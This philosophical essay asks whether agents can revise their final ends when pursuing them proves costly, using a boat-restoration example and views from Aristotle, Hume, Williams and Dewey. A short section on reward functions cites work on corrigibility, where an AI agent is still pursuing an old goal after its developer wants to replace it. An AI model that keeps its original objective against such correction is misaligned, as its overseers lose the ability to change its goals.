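# Whether agents can revise their ends when the costs of pursuing them become apparent

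## What it means to revise an end

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about or do, and a means is whatever the agent does or uses to achieve it. Hardly anyone doubts that people can choose means by reasoning. Someone who wants to reach an island before dark can work out that the ferry is faster than the bridge. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can also give her grounds to stop wanting to reach the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces the sceptical answer to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On the view that grew out of that remark, people's ends are psychological facts that they bring to deliberation, and they reason about how to achieve them. Opponents hold that an agent can drop, weaken, reshape or replace an end for reasons. The disagreement is sharpest when someone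 is partway to an end and learns that it will require her to give up much more than she expected.

A final end is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental end is one she pursues because it serves another end. These definitions follow Christine Korsgaard's distinction, restated in Langton (2007), between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of something else. An end can be both, as when someone runs for pleasure and to keep her blood pressure down. Korsgaard separates this distinction from the question of whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. So calling the restoration of a boat a person's final end describes how she pursues it, and leaves open whether old boats are good in themselves. A given end is one that an agent takes as fixed when she deliberates, considering only how to serve it, while a revisable end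 is one that she may change for reasons as she deliberates.

Here, the costs of pursuing an end are time, effort, and side effects. Effort includes money, since somebody has to earn it. Side effects are consequences that the statement of the end does not mention.

### A boat and four readings

A woman restoring an old wooden sailing boat has allowed thirty weekends for the work. After fifteen, she lifts the cabin floor and finds rot running through the frames. Repairing it will take far more money than she set aside and sixty extra weekends, so she will lose most of her weekends with her children for the next two years. What happens to the children is a side effect, because the phrase "restore the boat" doesn't mention them. The fifteen weekends she has already spent are a sunk cost, which no choice can recover. The remaining cost, meaning what it will still take to reach the end, has risen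 from fifteen weekends to seventy-five.

Some weeks later she has given up the restoration as she first planned it, and a friend says she has changed her end. The friend could mean at least four things.

Perhaps she wanted the boat only to go sailing, and now she charters one every July. In that case she has changed her means. Sailing is still her final end, and restoring the boat was an instrumental end that she learned, from the rot, was a poor way to achieve it. In everyday speech people call this a change of goal. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning can take from human causal reasoning, gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend, and whose immediate goal then shifts to fixing the bicycle. The cyclist's further end is still to see the friend.

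Or she may have cared about both the boat and her children for their own sake, and the new facts led her to choose her children. Money aside, suppose a finished boat is worth 100 to her and each weekend with her children is worth 2. At the outset she expected the work to take 30 weekends, plus a one in ten chance of serious rot that would add 60 more, for an average of 36. Those weekends were worth 72 to her, less than the boat, so she was right to start. Now she knows the rot is there and 75 weekends of work remain. Those are worth 150, more than the boat, so she is right to stop. Her priorities haven't changed, since a finished boat is still worth fifty weekends to her, but she has learned how much work it needs.

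A third possibility is that she carries on but settles for a boat that floats instead of one that races. A racing hull needs new frames throughout, but a boat for calm days in the bay needs only a sound repair to the worst of them. If her end was to "get the old boat back on the water", and she had no settled view of what that required, she has made a vague end definite enough to say what would count as achieving it. Philosophers call this specification. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from an end to its means. The change counts as specification only if the end was open to begin with. If she had definitely wanted to race and now accepts a boat that merely floats, she has replaced her end with a lesser one.

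Finally, she may have stopped caring about the boat for its own sake, which is the loss of a final end. She used to go out to the shed just to look at it, and now she doesn't. In the invented numbers, the boat's value has dropped from 100 to 20, regardless of what a weekend is worth. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) gives similar cases: a workaholic whose priorities shift after an illness, and a businessman who survives a plane crash and gives the rest of his life to charity. Dietrich and List find it unsatisfactory to explain the businessman's change entirely by what he learned from the crash, perhaps about the risks of flying or the shortness of life. They seem right, since he presumably already knew that he would die.

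Real cases will often be mixed. A person can learn that a project is expensive and come to care less about it for that reason, all in the same afternoon.

### Which readings trouble the view that ends are given

Philosophers who hold that ends are given can easily explain a change of means, because on their view the job of reasoning is to choose means. Their view can also allow for abandoning an end. Many philosophers accept an instrumental requirement that an agent must either take the means she believes necessary to her end or give up the end. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports is widely discussed, the requirement doesn't favor either option. The woman violates it only if she still intends to have a restored boat, believes that this requires new frames, and doesn't intend to replace them. She can satisfy it by giving up the boat. The dispute is therefore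 about what leads her to take one option rather than the other.

Defenders of given ends can also explain a shift in the balance between ends. Followers of Hume now consider an agent's whole set of ends, so that a person can criticise one of her ends by appeal to the rest. She may put her desire for leisure second, for example, because it gets in the way of a career that matters more to her. She can put the boat second to the children in the same way, without any standard from outside her own ends. This is a strong reply, and defenders of given ends can try it on nearly every story about someone who "came to see" that a project was not worth it. But it assumes that the boat had a settled worth before the rot came to light, which John Dewey would have denied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that people cannot judge an end's worth apart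 from the costs of reaching it.

Specification is more awkward for the view that ends are given. Many of people's largest aims are vague. They want to succeed in their careers or be loyal to their friends without being clear about what that requires. Until they make such an end more precise, they have nothing definite to find means to and no ranking of outcomes to maximize. They have to think first, and they seem to be thinking about the end itself. A defender of given ends can answer that the woman is finding out what she wanted all along, or that she is simply picking. This answer is somewhat plausible, because such reflection has no clear criteria of success and it is often hard to say when it is finished. But "simply picking" poorly describes someone who spends a month working out what she wanted from a boat.

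The loss of a final end is the most troublesome reading, but only when the loss comes about through reasoning. Followers of Hume can accept that illness, age and boredom change what people care about, since such changes need not involve reasoning. They cannot accept that the woman became indifferent by thinking about the boat and what it was doing to her family, and seeing, correctly, that it did not merit that kind of devotion. Economists have often worked with a stricter view. In standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List describe it, an agent's fundamental preferences are fixed, and any change in what she prefers to do comes from new information about what her options will lead to. This rules out the loss of a final end, whether reasoned or not. The two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence that people's deepest priorities change counts heavily against the economists' claim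 and has little bearing on the Humean one.

### What an onlooker can tell

Suppose the friend can judge only by what the woman does. She sells the hull in October and charters a boat in July. This is consistent with a change of means, but also with a shift in the balance, because chartering takes two weeks and restoring takes two years. It is even consistent with the loss of the final end, as long as she still likes sailing. If she had patched the hull and kept it, the friend could not tell whether she had made a vague end more specific or had wanted a racing boat and found it too expensive. Asking her may not help much, since she could naturally say "it wasn't worth it" in every one of these cases.

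Philosophers' examples have the same ambiguity. In a review of Richardson's book on reasoning about final ends, Garver imagines someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medical training and practice. Garver thinks this person has replaced his first end with one he now considers better. That may be right, but if his end was to have a respected and well-paid profession, medicine was only a means to it, and he has not revised a final end.

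In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain every change in behaviour by a change in prices or incomes. A broad notion of price makes this possible. On their account, households want "commodities" that they produce from market goods, their own time and their skills, rather than the goods themselves. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is what it costs to produce, including time. For example, the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall thought that people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it because their tastes change. Stigler and Becker answer that practice makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation, which lowers the shadow price of appreciation, so the listener consumes more of it.

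The same theory can easily explain the boat case. Suppose the woman gets pride in her craft from her work in the shed. The rot raises the shadow price of that pride, so she seeks less of it. The theory can even explain the case where she seems to have stopped caring. After a month away she is out of practice, so an hour's work yields less pride and the shadow price rises again. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. That is a defensible policy for economists, but it provides weak evidence about what went on in the woman's mind, because an ingenious theorist can fit such an explanation to any conduct, and so the fit gives no reason to prefer it in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that if theorists infer preferences from behaviour alone, virtually anything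 a person does will count as maximizing. To tell whether the cost outweighed the woman's end or she no longer had that end, an onlooker would have to find out what she does when the cost goes away.

### Objectives written down in advance

A utility function assigns a number to every complete outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, she multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

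A reward function gives an AI system a numerical score at each step for its actions and their results. Engineers train or build the system to maximize the total score.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the branch of machine learning that works with such scores, describes the reward function as written by the user to encourage the behaviour he or she wants. How much of an end such a function can hold is disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, if this is accepted, a designer can express only goals that can be compared with one another on a common scale. The invented numbers for the boat relied on such a scale, since they set a finished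 boat equal to fifty weekends. A mother might well say that she has no such rate of exchange, but a reward function that covers both the boat and the weekends has to contain one.

The question of revising ends arises for a machine because somebody fixes its objective before the work starts, when nobody knows what problems the work will reveal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it, but nobody foresaw a problem like the rot in the boat.

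The robot has few of the woman's ways of responding. It can change its means, for example by using another door if the first one is shut. It can strike a different balance only if its reward function already assigns the vase a value. It has little left to specify, because the function is exact even if the designer's wish was vague. To stop caring about the box, it would need a different reward function, which usually comes from a person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from that situation. A developer sets an agent's goal, which the paper defines as a reward function together with a discount factor, a number that determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The developer may later realise that the goal was a mistake, or simply change their mind, and want the agent to accept a new one. Unlike the woman, who reconsidered the boat herself after finding the rot,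 the agent is still pursuing the old goal when the developer reconsiders it.

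## The case that reasoning cannot change a final end

### Aristotle's doctor

The claim that people reason only about how to reach their ends is much older than Hume. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to persuade, or a statesman about whether to establish law and order. Each assumes the end and looks for a way to reach it. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks what would bring that about, and so on until he arrives at something he can do himself. If a step proves impossible, for instance because it requires money he can't get, he gives up the search.

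The woman with the boat can use this procedure to plan the repair of its frames. A sound boat needs sound frames, new frames need timber and free weekends, and she has free weekends. But the procedure has no step at which she would give up the restoration because it takes too many weekends. She can weigh costs when choosing between ways of restoring the boat, and she ends the search if she meets an impossibility, but if the only way is possible and ruinous, nothing in the procedure rules it out. Aristotle recognizes such cases two chapters earlier, where he discusses people who throw goods overboard in a storm to save themselves and the crew. He remarks that it is sometimes difficult to determine "what should be chosen at what cost", but he doesn't say there whether settling such a question means deliberating about an end.

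Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends rules out. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" is more literally "things toward ends". As Cammack (2013) explains in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, David Wiggins, Terence Irwin, Martha Nussbaum and others take the phrase to include deciding what an end consists in. They have good reason to, because Aristotle thought that flourishing, the ultimate end of human life, consists of goods such as health, friendship and honour. Anyone who deliberates about those goods is therefore deliberating about what flourishing is. He also credits the wise with deliberating well about the good life in general. On this reading, a doctor takes healing for granted because he deliberated earlier about whether to become one.

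Cammack takes literally Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about "things toward ends". She argues that if this phrase covered the question of what the end is, his repeated distinction between ends and things toward them would disappear. She also points out that when he describes inquiry into what flourishing consists in, he uses verbs meaning "consider", "examine" or "define", never the verb for deliberating. For him, deliberation concerns only what is in our power. Nature sets our ultimate end, so we can't choose it, though we can reason about it in other ways.

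Cammack's reading seems the better account of Aristotle's wording, but it gives little support to anyone who thinks the woman cannot deliberate about giving up her boat. On this reading, the only ends Aristotle assigned to human beings as such were flourishing and its parts. From the woman's own point of view, restoring a boat would count as a means, and she could deliberate about it as freely as about which varnish to use.

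### What Hume allowed reason to do

Hume's denial goes further, because it covers reasoning of every kind. He argued for it in the section of his *Treatise* called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, where "passion" means both desires and emotions. Reasoning about cause and effect shows people what leads to what, but they care about a cause only if they already care about something it leads to. Reasoning therefore cannot motivate anyone by itself. Hume infers that it cannot hold a passion back either, since "Nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse". He adds that a belief can be false because it is a kind of copy, which may fail to match its object, whereas passions such as anger and thirst don't represent anything and so cannot conflict with the truth.

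Hume does allow that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he says, the fault strictly lies in the judgment. Once the person sees the mistake, the passion yields "without any opposition". Someone might want a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, but if they are convinced that it doesn't, the longing stops.

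Suppose the woman loved the hull because she believed her grandfather had built it, then finds another builder's name under the cabin floor. Hume would expect her desire to disappear, because it rested on a false supposition. Or suppose the rot has reached every timber and no repair will make the boat float. All her means are then insufficient, so she will stop willing the repairs, though she may still wish for the boat.

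Neither of these things happens in the original story, since the boat is the one she thought it was and seventy-five weekends of work will restore it. Hume calls means insufficient when they won't produce the end, regardless of what else they use up. So his two situations cover an end that turns out to be impossible, but not one that merely takes more time or effort than expected.

Her desire for the boat probably didn't rest on her mistaken estimate that the work would take about thirty weekends. If she had known about the rot from the start, she would presumably have wanted the boat just as much and decided not to begin. The bad news would show that her end was impossible only if she had wanted something more specific, such as a boat by next summer.

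On Hume's view, a high cost can move her only through a competing passion. Reason lets her see that work on the frames takes up weekends she could spend with her children, but it is her love for them that moves her. Hume lists "kindness to children" among the calm passions, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. He would use this to explain her saying that she had simply thought it over and seen that the boat wasn't worth it, and it is a good explanation of many such remarks. But it is harder to accept that, on his view, she would be making no mistake of reason if she admitted that the weekends were the greater good and carried on with the boat anyway.

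### Instrumentalism after Hume

Modern philosophers who take up Hume's position usually add a rule about what people ought to do. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines the position as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends cannot be more or less rational. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that philosophers once commonly took this to be all there is to practical rationality, and cites David Gauthier and James Dreier as examples. In Dreier's version, someone who desires a thing and believes that an action will get it ought to take that action. Hume's own text contains no such "ought". Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason*, describes practical reason on Hume's view as theoretical reason in the service of desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hume may have been sceptical about norms of practical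 reason altogether.

Dreier's rule alone cannot settle what the woman should do about the boat. She wants the boat and believes that new frames will get it, so she ought to buy timber. She also wants time with her children and believes that staying at home will get it, so she ought to stay at home. Christine Korsgaard raises a deeper objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She argues that such a rule can't be the only norm, because people are required to take the means only if other norms direct them to adopt certain ends. If the boat isn't worth having, it is hard to see why its need for new frames should give the woman a reason to buy them. An instrumentalist can fall back on the weaker requirement that she either take the means or give up the end, but she then needs some other basis for choosing between the two.

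Fehige thinks the answer depends on the strength of the woman's desires. He holds that a person desires something if picturing it fully and vividly would please her more than picturing its absence, and that the greater the pleasure, the stronger the desire. On his view, it is rational for a person to do whatever she believes will best satisfy her desires overall, and that can include changing them. Someone who can't have what she wants may be better off wanting something else, and Fehige mentions cravings for cigarettes and love for people who don't return it. The woman could have a reason to stop caring about the boat if caring about it will only make her miserable. So even on an instrumentalist theory, the costs of pursuing a final end can give her a reason to drop it. But this reason doesn't depend on the boat's merits, since a prisoner could have the same reason to stop longing for freedom.

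When reflection seems to remove a desire, Fehige denies that the desire was ever there. In a case he discusses from John McDowell, someone seems to want to tell the truth until he realises that this would mean betraying a friend's secret. McDowell holds that the discovery has silenced the desire. Fehige thinks the person has discovered that he never wanted to tell the truth as such, and at best wanted to tell it without betraying a friend. By the same reasoning, if the woman's longing vanishes when she grasps what restoring the boat will do to her family, she never wanted it restored, and at best wanted it restored without that loss.

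Fehige asks what the earlier desire could have consisted in if a harder look at its object was enough to dispel it. Fairly plainly, it consisted in the woman's fifteen weekends of work and her going out to the shed just to look at the boat. His redescription is consistent, but it makes his thesis true by definition, because anything that reflection removes then counts as never having been an end. It also adds conditions to her original desire that she had never considered.

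### Williams on deliberation

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) starts from a simplified version of Hume's position but allows reasoning to do far more. He ties a person's reasons to what she could reach by deliberating rationally from her "subjective motivational set", which contains her desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and ways of evaluating things. In later work he called the path from that set to an action a "sound deliberative route". Deliberating soundly includes correcting false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in the bottle if it is petrol. It also includes finding the cheapest or most pleasant way to satisfy a desire, fitting several desires together by taking them in order, working out what would make an evening entertaining, and deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more.

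The woman can do most of this with the boat. She could put it under a tarpaulin until the children leave home. If she has to choose, she can ask whether the boat or the weekends matter more to her. Williams thinks she can answer without supposing that both provide different amounts of a single commodity, so she doesn't need the exchange rate from the invented numbers.

She can also use her imagination, and here Williams disagrees with Fehige. Williams says people sometimes want a thing because they haven't imagined well enough what it would be like, and they may stop wanting it once they do. Suppose the woman pictures the second winter, with a lamp on in the shed while her daughter plays a match across town, and finds that she no longer wants the boat. On Williams's account, deliberation has removed that desire from her motivational set, and if she had wanted the boat for its own sake, she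 has lost a final end by reasoning.

Williams still holds, with Hume, that reasoning needs something in the agent to start from. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that if Owen had a reason to enlist anyway, deliberating correctly would have to give him a new motive, but he has no motive from which to reach it. Similarly, if the woman cared nothing for her children, her money or her time, people could call her selfish or cruel for carrying on with the boat, but Williams would think they were bluffing if they called her irrational. His view limits where reasoning can begin, but it still allows her to reason her way out of a final end if she does care about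 those things.

A stricter follower of Hume will say that picturing the winter merely caused her to lose interest, as an illness might have. Williams, however, sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, and *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces this partly to his view that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. His vagueness makes it hard to know whether the woman reasoned well, but it is a bigger problem for those who deny that reasoning can change final ends, since they have to say where reasoning stops.

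### The regress argument

One argument for that denial does not depend on Hume's view of the passions. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets it out while asking whether a machine could learn what to value for its own sake, and he traces its roots to Aristotle and Hume. It goes like this:

1. An arbitrary change doesn't count as learning. If a blow to the head happened to improve someone's thinking, she wouldn't have learned anything.
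2. Learning therefore needs feedback, which measures the gap between how things are and how they should be.
3. To learn a final end, an agent would have to adjust it by some measure of success, and so against a further standard.
4. But an end that she adjusts against a further standard is an instrument for meeting that standard.
5. So the end was not final after all. The standard was her real final end, and she hasn't learned that.

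If she corrects the standard too, she needs another standard to correct it by, and the same argument applies to that one. Petersen illustrates ordinary learning with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess well by playing against itself. It came to value its queen above its knights, but it will sacrifice the queen when that leads to a win. The queen had only instrumental value to it, and winning remained its final end.

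On this argument, there are two possible explanations for the woman's decision. If she gave up the boat because it was making her unhappy, then happiness was her final end and the boat was a way of pursuing it. If she didn't judge the boat by any other end, her ends merely changed, as they might with age. Petersen finds a similar ambiguity in Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge's final end seems to change from hoarding wealth to spreading good cheer, but perhaps he wanted to be happy all along and was wrong about how to achieve it. Nick Bostrom likewise says that in one design for a machine that learns values, learning changes only the machine's beliefs about its goal.

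The fourth step is the weak one. AlphaZero's queen is an instrument because the program will trade it for anything that serves winning better. But people can correct something against a standard without treating it as an instrument. They correct their beliefs for consistency, but they don't hold beliefs in order to be consistent. If they did, they could be more consistent by believing almost nothing. Similarly, the woman may notice that the boat clashes with nearly everything else she cares about and stop wanting it for that reason. It doesn't follow that she wanted the boat for the sake of having coherent ends. If she wanted only coherence, she should be just as content with any other coherent set of ends, such as wanting nothing but sleep.

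Petersen thinks that coherence can guide an agent in making a vague final end more specific. He then suggests that maximal coherence is such an agent's true and fixed final goal, but he also says that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because an agent must already want other things. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. Even if coherence is an end, this conclusion is much weaker than the one Hume's followers need. The woman could still revise her attachment to the boat, or to any other particular thing, and only her way of judging among them would stay fixed.

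Experience might also serve as the standard. Elijah Millgram's *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) attacks the view that all practical reasoning is about means, and Fehige quotes a later remark by Millgram that "we must be able to learn new interests from experience". Suppose that after fifteen weekends the woman finds that the work gives her none of the satisfaction she expected. A follower of Hume could say that satisfaction was her final end and the boat has proved a poor source of it. One test would be to offer her a pill that made sanding delightful. If satisfaction were all she wanted, she would have every reason to take it and carry on. But she might well refuse, because she thinks the dullness revealed something about the project that the pill would only hide. Fehige himself denies that people want only pleasure. He thinks we would do sleeping people no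 favour by connecting them to a pleasure machine for the rest of their lives.

A better reply for the follower of Hume is that she was wrong about what the work would be like, just as he was wrong about the taste of the fruit. Many disappointments are mistakes of this kind. Anyone who rejects this reply in her case has to hold that she already knew what the work would be like, and that she learned how much it was worth by doing it. Hume's followers deny that there is any such fact about its worth to learn. The regress argument can't show that they are right, because it assumes that a standard for correcting ends must itself be an end.

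## How the cost of the means changes the value of the end

The American pragmatist John Dewey rejected the assumption behind the regress argument. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people start to question an end when something goes wrong, and judge the answer by whether it resolves that difficulty. The standard therefore comes from the situation and can change as they learn more about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who doubts her original diagnosis after a treatment fails, and so changes her mind about what the problem was as well as how to solve it.

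### Prizing, appraising and ends-in-view

Dewey called holding something dear "prizing". He meant behaviour more than feeling, since to prize a thing is to go after it, keep it or look after it. A baby that turns towards a voice is already prizing, though it has no idea what it is after. Appraising means judging how much a thing is worth, given what it takes to get and what it leads to. The two words share a root, as McDonald points out in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, but prizing is more personal.

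People prize things all the time but appraise them only occasionally. Someone who eats ice cream out of habit has no reason to ask whether she should until she notices that it gives her a stomach ache. Then she has to consider whether to take pills, switch to a lactose-free brand or give it up. Valuation happens "only when there is something the matter", according to a passage of *Theory of Valuation* quoted in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961).

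When she thinks the problem through, she forms an end-in-view, a foreseen result that guides what she does now and stays open to correction. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argues that all ends begin this way. People threw things before there were targets. They liked some of the results and set up targets so that they could throw better. A sailor heading for a harbour steers by the thought of it, and when he arrives he will have something else to do. Dewey therefore calls an end-in-view a means in present action.

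Dewey also distinguishes an end from a wish. People dreamed of flying for centuries, but on his account this was only a wish until they studied how a bird, which is heavier than air, stays up. So a person who hasn't yet looked into the means doesn't have a finished end to compare with its cost, because looking into the means is part of forming the end. The woman had looked into them when she allowed thirty weekends for the boat, but she had missed the rot. Her plan was what he calls a "mere tentative sketch" in *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*. He expected that acting on such a sketch would usually reveal something its maker had overlooked, and that she would then have to add to it or subtract from it.

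### The walker and the ditch

Dewey's example of a walker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows the whole process. She is walking to a lake out of habit, without thinking about it, when she comes to a deep ditch. At first she only feels uneasy and stops. Then she considers rough ideas, such as jumping across or building a bridge, each of which describes both her problem and a way to solve it. These ideas lead her to check how wide the ditch is and whether there is a log nearby.

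The walker finds a log, but it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her seriously. She also sees a hungry-looking bear on the far bank. Working out how to cross has taught her something about whether to cross. The lake now seems less attractive, and she wants to stay on her own side. Dewey concludes that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before investigating what it costs and what reaching it will lead to. The walker gives up a crossing she could probably manage, whereas Aristotle's doctor gives up his search only when he meets an impossibility.

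An obvious objection is that she was afraid of injury before she saw the ditch. If she hadn't minded a broken leg, the narrow log would have given her no reason not to go to the lake. She seems to have discovered a conflict between two things she already cared about, as Hume would have expected.

Dewey accepts the premise. He says that judgment always runs up at some point against "the brute act of holding something dear", and that without such attachments a person would have nothing to deliberate with. He replies that none of them is permanently exempt from question. The walker takes her fear for granted at the ditch, but if she keeps turning back from pleasant places, she may come to ask whether she has grown too timid. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one fixed final end must underlie all the others. It is less effective against modern followers of Hume, who already accept that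 people can criticise any of their ends by appeal to the rest.

It also matters whether the lake appeals to the walker any less than before. If a farmer laid a wide plank across the ditch the next morning and the bear had gone, she would presumably carry on to the lake. If so, she wanted to be there just as much as before, and rejected only a route that meant crossing a narrow log and facing a bear. Of the four ways an end can seem to change, this is a shift in the balance between ends.

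Dewey's vocabulary makes the change sound larger than it is. He used "desire" to mean something closer to an intention or plan, and "prizing" to mean a tendency to go after a thing. In both senses, the walker desires the lake less as soon as she turns round. But Hume's followers never denied that people drop plans when they learn what the plans involve. The critics' complaint that Dewey confuses an end with the plan for achieving it is fair here.

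His defenders could answer that people can only ever choose whole plans. She can reach the lake by a dangerous crossing or stay where she is, and it would be mad to decide without considering the crossing. They are right about that, and a utility function also accounts for the crossing, since it ranks complete outcomes. But this shows only that she should judge the whole trip before she sets off, not that the value she puts on being at the lake depends on how she gets there.

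### The man who needs a suit

Dewey's opponents can generalize their view of the walker by saying that a person brings attachments to a decision, each with its own strength, and that their combined strength determines the decision. Dewey meant his example of a man buying a suit to show that some of these strengths do not exist before the person starts deciding.

The man usually cares more about durability and a low price than about style. Imagine that he gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and scores two suits out of ten:

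| | Low price | Durability | Style | Total with usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain suit | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Stylish suit | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.0 |

With these weights he should buy the plain suit. But he needs a suit for interviews that he expects to lead to a much better-paid job. On reflection he decides that price should count for 0.2, durability for 0.1 and style for 0.7 in this purchase. The plain suit now scores 4.7 and the stylish one 7.4.

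Dewey thought that the man sets these weights in the course of choosing, because if he had settled them beforehand, he would have nothing to deliberate about and could simply take the suit that best fitted his priorities. But a man with settled priorities might still have to work hard to find out which suit satisfies them. Dewey's opponents can also easily explain the new weights. Suppose the stylish suit costs £250 more and raises his chance of the job from 30 to 40 per cent, and the job pays an extra £10,000 a year. The higher chance is then worth an average of £1,000 to him in the first year alone. He has always wanted money, and style has become a better way to get it, so he can give style more weight without any change in what he wants for its own sake.

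Other parts of the example are harder to explain in this way. The man also expects his tastes to change once he is richer, and Dewey saw that he could respond to this in more than one way. He could buy the expensive suit because he will soon be the sort of person who enjoys it. Or he could reason that he can't predict his later tastes, so this suit needs to last only until he gets the job and durability hardly matters. He can know how much he cares about price and style today without knowing how far to defer to tastes he doesn't have yet. An opponent can insist that he must have some further priority that settles this, but most people buying a suit have never considered the question, so he probably has to make up his mind in the shop.

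Dewey agreed with Aristotle up to a point. The man starts deliberating because he needs something to wear, and he stops once he has a suit. He doesn't deliberate about either of these. But he aims to get a *suitable* suit, and he does deliberate about that, because when he walked in he had no definite idea of what would be suitable for a man about to change his income. When he decides, he settles what he was trying to get. This is specification, a part of Dewey's thinking that Richardson later developed. The suit is much better evidence for it than the ditch is, although the end is modest and nobody would call it final.

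### Burning down houses to roast pigs

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey attacks the idea of judging an end apart from its means by retelling Charles Lamb's comic 1822 essay. According to *Upon Roast Pig*, an illustrated edition of the essay, mankind ate its meat raw for the first "seventy thousand ages". In the summary given by Food Canon's *You don't need to burn a whole house down* (2013), a boy called Bo-bo burns down the pigsty while playing with fire in his father's absence. He touches one of the pigs, scorches his fingers, licks them, and becomes the first person to taste crackling. His father is horrified until he tries some. They keep the discovery to themselves, but the neighbours notice how often their house now catches fire.

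In Dewey's version, people keep building houses, shutting pigs inside and burning the houses down. He asks why this is absurd, since they wanted roast pork, got it, and found it as good as they had hoped. If an end has its value quite apart from the means, the practice isn't absurd. It looks ridiculous only when someone compares the pork with the houses burned to produce it and with the other ways of roasting a pig.

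That is a good reason to consider the costs, but the story shows very little about whether ends change. These people want houses as well as pork, and a grill would let them have both. As a follower of Hume would say, they are simply using bad means. Once somebody invents the grill, they will probably eat more pork than before. To test Dewey's view, one would have to imagine a village where burning a house really is the only way to roast a pig. The villagers might then give up pork, but like the walker, they would still want it, and they would go back to eating it if someone brought them a grill.

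Dewey also argued from the story that anyone who remembered the houses would enjoy the meal less, because the thought of the needless loss would spoil some of the pleasure. He concluded that even immediate enjoyment has no "intrinsic value" apart from what brought it about. His critics reply that this confuses two kinds of value. They argue that the taste of roast pork is good for its own sake, whatever anyone burned to cook it, and that the loss of a house makes eating it a bad choice without turning the taste into a means to something. They also deny that means and ends have equal standing, since people often care about an end and not at all about the means, and a burned house is no part of the meal it produced. Yet in *Aims in Education* Dewey calls the distinction between means and ends "only one of convenience".

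In the "Educational Values" chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey writes that some goods "are just goods". If everything were good only for something else, he says, we could never stop asking what it was good for. He imagines a man who enjoys talking to friends, hearing a symphony and eating a meal at different times. Each is good in itself, and the man has no need to rank them. But if he can have only one this evening, he has to ask what each would contribute. If he has just eaten and seldom hears music, he will choose the concert. Dewey says the man is then treating the concert and the meal as means to some further end.

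Dewey seems right that people rank such goods only when they have to, but wrong that ranking turns them into means to a further end. Williams's account of choosing between conflicting desires doesn't need a further end. Dewey also accepts the most doubtful step in the regress argument by requiring such an end for every comparison. He would have done better to rely on his idea that people judge a solution by whether it resolves the situation.

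Korsgaard's distinction between how people value a thing and where its value comes from is a better defence of Dewey's claim about the pork. A villager can eat roast pork purely because he likes it and still think it less worth having when a neighbour has lost her home for it. Dewey can say this without denying that there are final ends.

### Picking one consequence out of many

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey applies the same reasoning to the maxim that the end justifies the means. People usually object that the maxim ignores the morality of the means, but Dewey thinks the mistake goes further, because disregarding the means is a way to avoid noticing their other results. He agrees that only results can justify or condemn an action, but says that all of them must count. Even if a lie saved a man's soul, it would still have the effects on trust for which people condemn lying. He compares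 fixing on one welcome result and ignoring the rest to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is larger than the mountain it hides.

His examples are captains of industry and statesmen who think their country's welfare excuses anything, but he adds that everyone does this when they want one thing intensely. He suspects that people avoid looking at the other consequences because they half know what they would find. The woman might be doing this when she tells a friend that she spends her weekends "restoring a boat". She is also spending her savings and missing her daughter's matches, and these matter just as much when she leaves them out of her description.

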